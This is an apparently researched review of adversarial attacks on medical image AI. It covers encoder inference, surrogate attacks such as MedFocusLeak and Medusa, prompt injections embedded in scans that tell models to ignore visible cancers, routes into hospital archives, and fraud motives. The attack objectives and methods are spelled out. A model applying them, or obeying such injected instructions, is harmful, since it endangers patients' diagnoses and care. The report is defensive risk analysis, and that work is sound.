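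This way of measuring similarity would not work on a service that accepts one scan at a time and attaches its own prompt. The attacker would have to compare two reports instead, much as Fu and colleagues compared the labels from their classifiers. If the chest CT service reported no nodules for nearly every noise image, all the candidates would have similar scores and the test could not distinguish between them. A service that checks whether its input looks like a chest CT might also reject the noise images.

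### How reliable is the test?

Fu and colleagues' attack can identify a wrong encoder when the right one is missing from the list, although they state in their introduction that it never does. They removed the right encoder from the list for six of the classifiers, and in one case the test identified a wrong one. When they did the same for LLaVA, the highest remaining z-score was 1.52, so the test correctly identified no encoder.

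The false positive rests on very little evidence. Judging by the scores in the original test, the wrong encoder had one matching response out of 50 and the other four candidates had none. One match was enough because the z-score measures how far a candidate stands out from the rest, even when all the scores are low. The test also correctly identified the CLIP encoder behind a food classifier from a single match in 50, so that result is weak too.

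The z-score also has a ceiling that depends on the number of candidates, N. A candidate stands out most when all the others have equal scores, but its own high score also raises the mean and the standard deviation. The largest possible value is therefore:

maximum z = (N − 1) / √N

| Number of candidates | Largest possible z-score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 2.04 |
| 7 | 2.27 |

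With four or fewer candidates, no encoder can reach the threshold of 1.7, however clear the evidence. With five, an encoder can reach it only if the other four scores are almost equal. The false positive occurred with five candidates, where the threshold is hard to reach, so the rate of one error in six may not hold for longer lists.

This ceiling gives a provider no real protection, because an attacker who suspects one of three medical encoders could add several general ones to the list or use a different statistical test. It matters more to someone checking a service for this weakness, because with a short list the test would always make the service look safe.

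The evidence on vision-language models comes from one successful identification of one model. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) shows that such a result can generalise poorly. It examines a method for recognising text models from the number of tokens a service counts in a prompt. The method was perfect on the cases used to develop it, but it gave a usable reading on only half of the new cases. It recognised half of the related pairs it could assess among them.

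Simple processing can also interfere with encoder inference. When Fu and colleagues compressed the incoming images as JPEGs, the test failed on both classifiers they tried. It worked again once they enlarged the images from 64 × 64 to 512 × 512 pixels before submitting them. They suggest building a service on several encoders as a stronger defence, since the current method assumes only one.

### What the attacker gains from the name

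An attacker who identifies the encoder can build a better surrogate. Fu and colleagues trained copies of an image classifier on its answers to 50,000 queries. On one set of pictures, a copy with the right encoder agreed with the original 98% of the time, compared with 74% for a copy with a wrong encoder and 19% for one trained from scratch. The classifier in these tests returned a score for every class, which a service that writes reports may not do.

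They also used LLaVA's encoder to make coloured mosaics that the model read as false health information. Each of the two published examples was the best of 16 attempts. The attacker could change the whole picture by any amount, so these examples do not show that an attacker could hide a false finding in a real scan.

### Medical services and fine-tuned encoders

Fu and colleagues tested only non-medical services with unmodified encoders. A CT software provider has good reason to train a public encoder further, because general encoders learn mostly from everyday pictures. This training changes the features the encoder produces, so an image that matches a photograph under the public version may not match it under the provider's version.

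The LLaVA test gives some evidence that the method is sensitive to such changes. OpenAI made the 336-pixel CLIP encoder by training an earlier version, ViT-L/14, a little further on larger images. The earlier version was also a candidate, but it scored 0.61, no better than unrelated encoders. If a provider trains a public encoder further on CT scans, an attacker who has only the public version may well fail to recognise it. However, the larger input size could also explain the low score, and one example isn't enough to tell how much extra training would prevent recognition.

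An attacker who fails to recognise an encoder may still be able to attack it. The inference test relies on a close match under one encoder, while an attacker who uses several surrogates looks for image changes that mislead many encoders. A provider that has fine-tuned a public encoder could measure the remaining risk by making adversarial images on the public version and testing them on the fine-tuned one.

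Retraining does not remove all traces of a model's origin. Huang and colleagues compare the internal attention patterns of models, which record how strongly each word draws on each part of the image. Their method recognised derived models after five kinds of modification, including fine-tuning. The method needs full access to the model, so an outside customer could not use it, but an auditor working with the provider could.

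Ghosh and colleagues tested how well the MedFocusLeak attack transfers to medical and general-purpose models. Its medical attack success score was 0.672 on InternVL, an open general-purpose model, and 0.340 on MedVLM-R1, a specialised medical model. They attribute the lower score to MedVLM-R1's step-by-step reasoning. Its medical training or a less similar encoder could also explain the difference, and the comparison does not separate these causes.

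## Do these attacks work on medical images?

Researchers have made AI models misread medical images in many laboratory tests. But no published study appears to have tested the complete attack, in which an attacker guesses the hidden prompt from the model's clinical use and alters a patient's scan. Wang and colleagues give CT diagnosis as their example of a hosted service, but they tested InstructTA only on everyday photographs. The medical studies each cover part of this attack. MedFocusLeak had some success against commercial models, but its attacker starts from the real clinical prompt. Medusa's attacker doesn't need the prompt, but targets systems that look up earlier reports.

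### Early tests on image classifiers

Attacks on medical AI through surrogate models predate today's vision-language models. For *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (2021), Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues trained classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, label 14 conditions on chest X-rays, and find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Like much of the imaging AI that the FDA has cleared, these classifiers took no prompt. Any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. The attacker could not query the target, so the attack had to transfer from a surrogate.

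Bortsova and colleagues used a small budget in their main tests, equivalent to about 2.5/255. They measured performance by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for one that guesses. On chest X-rays, the AUC fell from 0.75 to between 0.55 and 0.57, depending on the attack method. When they moved the same pixel changes to random positions in the image, the AUC stayed at 0.75. This shows that the classifiers failed because of the pattern of the changes and not because the images were noisier.

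Even with this small budget, the changes left faint but visible traces on the X-rays, although they were almost imperceptible on the retinal and tissue images. Later medical studies often use budgets of 8/255 or 16/255, about three and six times as large. Changes that are hidden in a colour photograph may therefore be visible in an X-ray at the same budget.

Bortsova and colleagues also found that attacks on retinal images and X-rays transferred much better when both the target and the surrogate had started as networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. This held even when the two networks had different designs. For tissue samples, starting from ImageNet-trained networks did not improve the classifiers, and attacks transferred less well between them. Attacks also transferred less well when the surrogate's training images differed from the target's, and worse still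 when the designs differed too.

A CT service built on a public encoder shares one of these risk factors, though training on private scans should make attacks less likely to transfer. Bortsova and colleagues advised developers of security-critical systems not to rely only on standard networks and public data.

### MedFocusLeak and the image background

Ghosh and colleagues designed MedFocusLeak partly to address the visibility problem. The attack changes only the background, so a radiologist who reads the image independently can still see the lesion.

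A GPT-4 model produces the wrong diagnosis by changing a few words in a description of the image, such as the side of the body or the severity of a finding. Ghosh and colleagues place the edited text on a blank white picture, then refine the picture and the text together to create a target. A segmentation model outlines the main clinical region, and the attack selects the ten largest square patches outside it. The attack then alters these patches until random crops of the medical image have features similar to the target's, using four CLIP encoders as surrogates to compare them.

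The objective also includes a term for the model's attention to each part of the image. In simplified form, the attack tries to:

minimise D + λ × [ log(A_region) − log(A_background) ] while no pixel changes by more than ε

D is the distance between the features of the altered image and those of the target. A_region is the total attention on the clinical region, A_background is the total attention on the altered patches, and λ is the weight on the attention term. Shifting attention from the lesion to the background lowers the result.

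The encoders that compare the images never receive the clinical prompt, so an attacker who had to guess the prompt might do almost as well as one who knew it. Ghosh and colleagues did not test this.

The experiment used 1,000 public medical images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, mammograms and skin photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. A GPT-4 model compared the target model's answers to the altered and unaltered versions of each image and rated the change from 0 to 1. A high rating required a plausible change to an important clinical detail and no change in the type of scan. The rating instructions defined 0.7 or more as a successful attack, 0.4 to 0.6 as partial or ambiguous, and 0.3 or less as a failure.

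The study's combined score also accounts for how similar the altered image is to the original, as measured by a medical image encoder. Ghosh and colleagues define the score as the square root of rating × similarity, but the published main results match the product without the square root. For example, InternVL's published score is 0.67, which matches 0.79 × 0.85, while the square root would be 0.82. Another of their experiments appears to use the square root, so combined scores may not be comparable between experiments.

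| Model | Type | Average rating | Rating on CT | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | Open, general | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Open, general | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Medical | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | Commercial, general | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Commercial, general | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

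The average ratings for the last three models are calculated from the published ratings for the six types of image.

A rating of 0.48 could come from a mixture of clear successes and clear failures, or from many ambiguous changes, so it does not mean that 48% of the attacks succeeded. The judge also accepted any plausible clinical error, not just the one the attacker wanted, so the ratings are weak evidence of how often an attacker gets a chosen diagnosis. Ghosh and colleagues do not report ratings for images with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of each rating comes from the attack itself.

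Medical training alone does not seem to protect a model, because BioMedLlama-Vision did far worse than MedVLM-R1. Its ratings also varied widely, with 0.29 on mammograms and 0.93 on MRI. The ultrasound headings for BioMedLlama-Vision and GPT-5 include the word "predicted" without explanation, so those figures may not be direct measurements.

The budget made a considerable difference:

| Budget | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
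|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 8/255 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 16/255 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

At 8/255, the budget in the main InstructTA tests, the average ratings for Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1 were close to the range defined as failure in the judge's instructions. The choice of surrogates mattered even more. When Ghosh and colleagues removed one of the four surrogates, a large CLIP encoder trained on the public LAION collection, the attack had almost no effect on these two models, with ratings falling to 0.04 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.03 on MedVLM-R1.

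Older attacks developed on ordinary photographs also worked on medical images. On CT images, one of them scored 0.78 against BioMedLlama-Vision, compared with 0.80 for MedFocusLeak, the attack by Ghosh and colleagues. On GPT-5, MedFocusLeak's combined score was about a quarter higher than the best earlier attack's score of 0.33. Ghosh and colleagues write that it nearly doubled the best earlier score, which they give as 0.225, but their own results include the attack that scored 0.33.

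Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, also rated 30 images of each type for each of three attacks, on scales from 1 to 5. MedFocusLeak averaged 3.94 for the clinical harm of the wrong text, where 3 means mildly misleading and 5 means likely to cause a serious error. It averaged 3.5 for image quality, where 3 means the changes are noticeable but the image is still readable, and 5 means it looks the same as the original. The interns' ratings agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement).

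The image quality score does not support the claim that the changes are imperceptible. However, the interns compared the altered image with the original, which a radiologist at work would not have. In one published example, the model's description of a brain MRI changed from a possible tumour to a normal scan, an error that could delay treatment.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) gives further evidence that such attacks can affect commercial models. Its medical case study used a structured, radiology-style prompt, and altered images led GPT-4.1 to give confident misdiagnoses. Any misdiagnosis counted as a success, so this test does not show that an attacker can control the answer either.

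### Medusa and the search for earlier reports

Medusa, a study by Shang and colleagues, is closer to the hidden-prompt case because the attacker makes the altered image without using the provider's prompt. Each target system has a retriever, which matches an X-ray to stored reports, and a generator, which writes the answer.

Shang and colleagues built six such systems by combining each of three medical retrievers (PMC-CLIP, MONET and BiomedCLIP) with either LLaVA-7B, a general generator, or LLaVA-Med-7B, a version trained further on medical material. The knowledge base for each of the two tasks, pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), held 1,000 normal reports and 1,000 reports of the disease.

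The attacker alters a normal X-ray so that its features move towards false reports of disease and away from the correct report. Let s(x′, t) be the similarity between the altered image x′ and a report t. With false reports t₁ to t_K and the correct report t₀, the objective is:

A = sum, over false reports k, of exp( s(x′, tₖ) / T )

B = exp( s(x′, t₀) / T )

minimise −log( A / (A + B) )

T is a constant, 0.07 in these tests, that magnifies differences in similarity. The result approaches zero as the false reports become much better matches than the correct one. The attacker doesn't have the real retriever, so they optimise the image on other medical models and a general CLIP model. An extra term discourages changes that affect these models differently, since such changes are less likely to work on the real retriever.

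The tests used 100 chest X-rays that the systems had consistently classified as normal. An attack succeeded if the language model DeepSeek judged that the resulting report definitely indicated the disease. With a budget of 8/255, the success rates were:

| Retriever | Pneumonia, LLaVA-Med | Pneumonia, LLaVA | Oedema, LLaVA-Med | Oedema, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP | 98% | 90% | 90% | 84% |
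| MONET | 63% | 62% | 52% | 46% |
| BiomedCLIP | 66% | 57% | 68% | 61% |

Shang and colleagues claim an average success rate of over 90% with suitable settings. The average across all 12 combinations was 70% at 8/255 and 85% at 32/255. The average for the three retrievers exceeded 90% only for pneumonia reports written by LLaVA-Med at 32/255, where it was 93%. That budget is four times the 8/255 in the table, so a reader would be much more likely to notice the changes.

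The systems that used PMC-CLIP were easy to attack even with a budget of 2/255. At that budget, Medusa succeeded on 98% of pneumonia reports written by LLaVA-Med, and an older attack succeeded on 96%. Shang and colleagues list the same image encoder design, ViT-B/16, for PMC-CLIP and three of the four surrogates, which may have helped the attack transfer. PMC-CLIP may also be unstable under any small change to the image. A test with random noise would help distinguish these explanations, but the study does not include one.

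The knowledge base probably made the attack easier. Half the stored reports for each task described the disease, so a report picked at random had a 50% chance of being a false match. A hospital's collection would cover many more conditions, so an attacker might find it harder to make the system retrieve reports of one rare disease.

DeepSeek agreed with medically trained annotators on 96.6% of 500 reports, so it reliably detected whether a report mentioned the disease. But some reports it counted as successful attacks were not credible. One listed pneumonia in both lungs but also clear lungs, a contradiction that a radiologist would probably question. A published example at 8/255 was more convincing, with pneumonia in the lower right lung and otherwise mostly normal findings.

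The Medusa tests covered only false alarms on normal images, so the reported success rates do not show how well the attack would hide a real nodule. Each task also used only one provider prompt. A prompt instructing the generator to trust the new image over the retrieved reports might have changed the results.

### Instructions written into the image

A hidden instruction is a different kind of attack, but it also works without knowledge of the provider's prompt. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) told models to ignore a visible cancer. They used 18 cases, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue samples and skin photographs. Every image contained a confirmed malignant lesion. The ordinary prompt asked the model to describe the image and fill in a template.

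| Model | Lesions missed without the attack | Lesions missed with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The rates with the attack combine three methods: adding the instruction to the text prompt, to the image being assessed, or to an image sent just before it. An attacker who controls only the scan could not use the text method. Instructions in the assessed image were also harmful in most cases, though less so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instructions in an earlier image generally had less effect.

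Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2024) explain in an earlier version of the study that the attack success rate is the increase in the share of missed lesions. For GPT-4o, that share rose from 22% to 89%, an increase of 67 percentage points. In the Medusa tests, the rate is the share of altered images that produced a false report, so the two figures are not comparable.

Faint text was about as effective as clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of lesions with faint text, compared with 69% with clear text, presumably because it often failed to read the faint text. Asking the models to behave ethically cut the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not protect the other three models.

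The way the researchers presented the images limits how far the results apply to a CT service. In the earlier version of the study, Clusmann and colleagues made a single picture of 4,457 × 2,846 pixels that contained both the scans, each about 512 × 512 pixels, and the text or blank space. A service that shrank such a picture to 336 pixels across would reduce it about thirteenfold and probably make small text illegible. A service could also reject the file for its unusual size.

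*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models were still vulnerable. The study tested four models on 100 surgical video clips. When misleading text appeared throughout a clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that the attack can reduce accuracy whether or not a clip shows bleeding. Text denying bleeding reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77% on clips with bleeding, and text claiming bleeding reduced it from 90% to 67% on clips without bleeding. Each group had only ten clips, so the exact figures are uncertain.

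Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. In clips with bleeding, accuracy under attack rose from 42% to 67% for Qwen 2.5-VL but fell from 50% to 37% for GPT-o4-mini-high. Ghosh and colleagues credit reasoning for making MedVLM-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more resistant to altered pixels, but this result suggests that reasoning does not reliably protect models against written instructions.

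### From test images to clinical scans

These tests leave out much of the processing a scan goes through in a real service. Bortsova and colleagues assume the altered image goes straight into the network, and Ghosh and colleagues assume a single frame already in the format the model expects. Hospitals usually store CT scans in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, so an attacker who alters a stored scan has to make changes that survive the provider's windowing.

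Suppose a service uses a soft-tissue window from −160 to 240 Hounsfield units. Every value below −160 becomes black, including the air around the patient at about −1,000. To make that air 16 grey levels brighter after conversion, the attacker would have to raise its stored value to about −135, a change of 865 units. The patches would still look nearly black in the soft-tissue window, but a radiologist who switched to a lung window would see bright squares. If the service used a lung window from −1,350 to 150, the attacker would have to raise the value by only about 94 units to get the same 16 levels.

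This affects attacks like MedFocusLeak because the background of a CT slice can include the air around the body. A change of up to 16/255 in the converted image may require a much larger and more visible change to the stored scan. An attacker who could alter the image after conversion would avoid this problem, but would need access to a later point on the scan's route.

A CT scan also has many slices, and the attacker may have to hide a nodule in every slice where it appears. A 6 mm nodule appears in about six slices if they are 1 mm apart. If an attack worked on 60% of slices and each result were independent, the chance of hiding the nodule in all six would be 0.6⁶, or about 5%. The real chance would probably be higher because neighbouring slices look alike, so an attack that works on one is more likely to work on the next. Adding a false finding could be easier, since altering one slice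 might be enough.

Surgical video is roughly comparable to a scan made up of many slices, because a model has to combine many images in both cases. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 71% when text appeared near the start of a clip, and to 50% when the text stayed throughout. An attack on a few slices might likewise have less effect than one on the whole scan. However, a service that analyses only a few selected slices could lose this protection if the attacker knew which ones it used.

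The tested models also differ from the products that hospitals buy. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are commercial hosted models, but general-purpose ones, and the researchers supplied the prompts. The systems in the Medusa study were research prototypes. Those that used LLaVA-Med were right on only 78% to 85% of cases in the pneumonia task, even without an attack. None of these studies attacked an imaging product cleared by the FDA, so their success rates are poor estimates for any particular product.

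## How could an altered image reach a service, and what would follow?

Laboratory tests assume that the altered image reaches the model. A real attacker needs access to get it there, and that access also affects what else the attacker can do. Someone who can alter a scan in a hospital archive may be able to replace the scan or change the report instead.

### Points of entry

| Point of entry | Access required | Images within reach | Simpler means open to the same person |
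|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's own upload | An account with a service that accepts pictures from patients | The patient's own | Sending a picture of someone else |
| An image from another provider | The disc or file before the hospital imports it | Usually one patient's | Handing over another person's scan |
| A dishonest provider | None beyond normal work | All its own patients' | Reusing images or billing for care it never gave |
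| A hospital insider | Permission to change files in the archive | Whatever that person can open | Replacing a scan or editing a report |
| A compromised archive or gateway | A break-in to the network of the hospital or a supplier | Possibly every scan | Adding or removing a visible lesion, or demanding a ransom |

In *SoK*, a review of research on the security of healthcare AI, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that patients generally can't reach a hospital's AI systems. But patients supply their own data in telemedicine, and some might want a false negative to avoid the stigma of a diagnosis, or a false positive to move up a waiting list for surgery. This route suits skin photographs better than CT scans, which patients rarely handle except on a disc from another hospital.

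Clinicians and technicians have more access. They usually can't see inside the model, but they control its input and can read its output.

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) maps the ways into a hospital's imaging network. An attacker who controls the scanner's workstation, the picture archive or the cabling between them can reach every scan, while a radiologist's computer gives access to only some. The attacker might get in through a linked clinic, a deceptive email or an employee. A quick online search also found 842 archive servers exposed to the internet, although a stranger could not necessarily change the scans on them.

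Mirsky and colleagues then tested one route with a hospital's permission. They took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the archive network, then intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, which the network carried unencrypted. They learned that hospitals do not commonly encrypt this internal traffic, partly because some older equipment does not support it. The test took place at one hospital several years ago, so it is weak evidence of how easy the same test would be elsewhere today.

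Who sees an altered scan depends on where the attacker changes it. If an attacker changes a scan in the archive before anyone reads it, the radiologist and the AI service receive the same altered scan. If the attacker changes it at the gateway that forwards scans to the service, the radiologist's copy stays unaltered, so the changes don't have to be faint enough to escape a radiologist. A hospital could expose this second attack by comparing the two copies, which is one of several possible checks on an image's origin.

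### Who would gain?

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) made the best-known argument about motives in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, and it concerns money more than sabotage. US insurers pay according to codes for diagnoses and procedures. Some providers choose codes to earn more, so insurers demand test results as proof. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to also require an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before paying. Anyone who could secretly influence that algorithm could then influence the payments.

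Their main example is a dermatologist who earns a fee for each procedure. An insurer requires an AI model to confirm from a photograph that surgery is necessary, and the dermatologist alters the photographs so that the model always confirms it. If the dermatologist alters only borderline cases, even an expert reviewer would struggle to show that the model's answer was wrong. The AI is hypothetical, but the example is based on a real fraud. A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

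Drug companies and insurers, like providers, can have a motive to alter images. A drug company could alter the scans used to measure tumours in a clinical trial. An insurer could alter mildly positive eye images to avoid paying for operations, and patients would lose treatment they were entitled to. Chang and colleagues think outside organisations such as insurers may have the strongest financial motives, but these organisations have little access to the models and would probably need an accomplice.

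Mirsky and colleagues list possible aims that include murder and forcing a political candidate to withdraw. They also describe an extortionist who alters a few scans and demands payment to reveal which ones. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, considers attacks meant to hurt patients unlikely. He notes that researchers have known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, yet few people seem motivated to do it. The pacemaker comparison is reasonable for attacks on individual patients, but less so for extortion, where the attacker makes money from the disruption.

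### The simpler-means objection

A person who wants a false diagnosis or a fraudulent payment rarely needs to calculate pixel changes. In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Finlayson himself says that doctors and hospitals often bill for more expensive procedures than they performed. *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes fraud that already uses AI, but its examples involve invented identities and faked audio of patients giving consent. In one case, a company used an AI platform to enrol more than 300 people in Medicare plans in a single day without their knowledge.

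Fraud with real images can be even cruder. In *Pearl AI Computer Vision Breakthrough Allows Dental Insurers To Review 100%*, an announcement carried by InsuranceNewsNet, a supplier says one dental provider used the same X-ray of a toothless mouth to get dentures approved for almost 40 patients.

Finlayson and colleagues explain why a fraudster might alter an image rather than swap it for another. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints, so software can compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones or search for duplicates. A swapped image would fail such a check, but a slightly altered one would still match the right patient. In the dental case, the provider did reuse images, but the supplier's software caught it. If insurers routinely catch reused images, altering genuine ones becomes more attractive.

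In his 2019 FAQ, Finlayson adds that many doctors would hesitate, for legal and moral reasons, to submit another patient's image. He thinks they might be more comfortable rotating a genuine image or choosing the most favourable of several. He counts this as adversarial behaviour too, but it requires no surrogate model and no guess at a prompt. His reply is therefore a better reason to expect dishonest image selection than to expect the attacks that Wang and colleagues studied.

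He also conceded that he could find no insurer or regulator using image-reading AI to approve claims. That has changed in dentistry. Dental insurers were using AI to analyse X-rays by 2022, according to MIT News, and a product announcement in Dentistry33 says that such software automatically approves claims that meet an insurer's guidelines.

A dishonest dentist in that position would have the original images, know roughly what the software looks for and learn the decision on each claim. The dentist would resemble the attacker who knows the deployment domain, but would also get feedback. The software may, however, be a detector that takes no prompt, which would leave no prompt to guess. The objection that an attacker could use simpler means is weakest here, particularly if the insurer already checks for duplicates.

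An attacker inside a hospital archive could alter scans well enough to mislead both radiologists and AI. Mirsky and colleagues trained a generative model on public scans to add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it. Three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans where it had been added, and judged patients healthy in 94% of those where it had been removed. After learning about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancer and 87% of those with cancer removed. A lung cancer screening model got every altered scan wrong.

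This method fools the radiologist as well as the software, and it requires no knowledge of the service's encoder or prompt. An attacker who can alter archived images and wants a wrong diagnosis would therefore probably prefer it to faint pixel changes, because a radiologist who reads the faintly changed image could overrule the software's result.

### What a wrong answer does

With triage software, the main harm is delay. If an attacker hides a bleed on a head CT from the software, the radiologist can still find it, but perhaps too late. The same delay would usually matter much less for a lung nodule. False alarms cause harm by moving healthy patients ahead of real emergencies.

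When the software acts as a second reader, the radiologist reads the scan first and then looks at the software's findings. If the software misses a nodule, the patient is affected only if the radiologist missed it too, because the radiologist's own findings stand. If the software reports a nodule that isn't there, the error is more likely to have an effect, since it may lead to another scan or a biopsy.

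If an altered image causes the service to draft a wrong report, the radiologist starts from a wrong answer. When the draft says the lungs are clear but there is a nodule, the radiologist has to find the nodule in the images and notice that the draft omits it. Whether they catch the error depends largely on whether they read the scan before the draft.

If no clinician checks the result, an error can directly affect a decision about care. As Finlayson and colleagues note, the FDA announced in April 2018 that it had authorised the first image-reading algorithm to diagnose without a clinician's input, in this case for diabetic eye disease. A patient with a false negative might go without treatment until the next screening. Automatic approval of an insurance claim carries a similar risk because nobody looks at the image before the insurer pays.

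### Can radiologists recognise an altered image?

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested software and radiologists on altered mammograms. They trained generative models to insert cancerous tissue into normal images and remove it from images of cancer. They then ran the altered images through a breast cancer classifier they had built for the study.

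The classifier misread the altered versions of 251 (69.1%) of the 363 test images it had originally read correctly. Removing cancer worked on 42 of 44 images (95.5%), and inserting it worked on 209 of 319 (65.5%). Most of the errors were therefore false alarms, and the higher success rate for hiding cancer is based on a small number of images.

These images are weak evidence about attacks with a small perturbation budget, because Zhou and colleagues changed what the mammogram shows. If an image shows convincing fake cancer, a classifier that reports cancer is in one sense correct.

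Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real. Each radiologist correctly identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images and between 61% and 100% of the real ones. The radiologist who recognised every real image found only 35% of the altered ones.

Next, each radiologist studied 100 pairs of real and altered images and judged a new set. Two of them improved at finding altered images and one got worse, and detection rates still ranged from 27% to 70%. Zhou and colleagues did not ask for a diagnosis, so these figures do not show how many altered images would have led to the wrong treatment.

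Having radiologists screen for tampering by eye may be impractical, because they would also reject genuine images. The radiologist who found 71% of the altered images rejected about 6% of the real ones. If attackers altered one mammogram in 10,000 (an invented rate), this radiologist would probably catch it but would also reject about 600 genuine images.

Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert should catch faint pixel changes more easily, because the software's answer will not match the visible image. This is plausible if the expert judges the image independently. But neither they nor Mirsky and colleagues gave radiologists a false AI draft to correct, so their results do not show how often a radiologist would accept one.

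### Harm as a chain of probabilities

For an altered scan to harm a patient, several things have to happen in turn. The probability of harm is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the previous ones have happened:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(arrival | attempt) × P(wrong answer | arrival) × P(no correction | wrong answer) × P(injury | no correction)

The vertical bar means "given". "Arrival" means the altered image reaches the model with the changes intact, "wrong answer" means the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and "no correction" means nobody corrects the error in time.

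All the numbers in the table are invented. They describe 1,000 attempts to hide a serious finding, and each column gives the probability of one step.

| Use of the software | Arrival | Wrong answer | No correction in time | Injury | Patients injured per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 50% | 30% | 60% | 5% | 4.5 |
| Second reader | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 3 |
| Drafted report | 50% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 9 |
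| No clinician | 50% | 30% | 90% | 20% | 27 |

The same attack injures nine times as many patients without a clinician as with a second reader, although the model is equally easy to fool in both cases. Published success rates for attacks on medical images mostly describe the "wrong answer" column. A hospital that treated a 30% success rate as a 30% risk to patients would greatly overestimate the danger of each attempt.

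But multiplying typical values can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker can choose the cases. Borderline findings are easier to hide from the model, and a radiologist is less likely to object when the model misses them. If the wrong-answer rate rose to 50% and the no-correction rate to 60%, the drafted-report row would give 30 injuries instead of 9. Feedback also helps the attacker. If each of three independent attempts has a 30% chance of working, there is a 66% chance that at least one does.

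For fraud to succeed, the insurer must pay the false claim before anyone detects it. A patient may undergo an unnecessary operation in the process.

### Incidents and the focus of research

The probability of an attempt is the hardest to estimate. Finlayson and his co-authors wrote in a March 2019 policy paper in *Science* that nobody had yet identified a cutting-edge adversarial attack in healthcare, according to Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack* (2019). That statement is more than seven years old, and insurers have since begun to use image-reading AI.

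Hospitals face attackers. Amador Medina and colleagues cite 458 ransomware incidents in the health sector in 2024. They also report that Chinese hacking groups have delivered malware through medical image files, but hiding malicious code in a file is different from altering the picture to mislead a model.

An attack on an AI service could also pass for an ordinary mistake. Zhou and colleagues' classifier missed 30 of 74 real cancers before anyone altered an image. A hospital using software like that would have little reason to suspect tampering when the software missed one more, so a lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that none had happened.

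Researchers have studied the attack much more than how it would work in a hospital. Chang and colleagues collected 101 articles on the security and privacy of healthcare AI from the previous ten years. Of the studies, 43.8% concerned evasion, the category that includes adversarial examples, and 41.1% concerned image diagnosis. Only 8.2% dealt with availability, which covers attacks that degrade or disrupt a whole system. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of studies if the total is 73, but not if it is 101, so they probably describe only a subset, perhaps the studies of attacks.

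The amount of research on a threat is a poor guide to how often it occurs. Chang and colleagues note that patient privacy and ethical concerns keep most of this research on public datasets and in controlled settings, which may not capture the risks in a working hospital.

Their own evasion experiment has the same limitation. They gave the attacker full access to BiomedCLIP, as a malicious service provider might have, and used 100 images that the model had classified correctly. With a budget of 8/255, an untargeted attack cut accuracy to 5% and a targeted one cut it to 32%. However, the model only had to recognise categories such as brain MRI, chest X-ray and types of tissue slide, and a radiologist would immediately notice if software mistook a chest X-ray for a brain MRI.

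## What can providers do, and what do regulators require?

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Security engineers still assume that an attacker knows how a system works, and they rely only on secrets that are hard to guess and easy to replace.

A hidden prompt is a weaker secret than an encryption key. Someone who gets one bit of a key wrong can't read the message, but an attacker who guesses roughly what a prompt asks may do nearly as well as one who has the exact words. The provider can reword the prompt in minutes, but an attacker can still guess roughly what it asks from the clinical use that the provider advertises.

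OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat a system prompt (their standing instructions to a model) as a secret or use it as a security control. Attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules and formatting requirements by using the application, even without seeing the exact wording.

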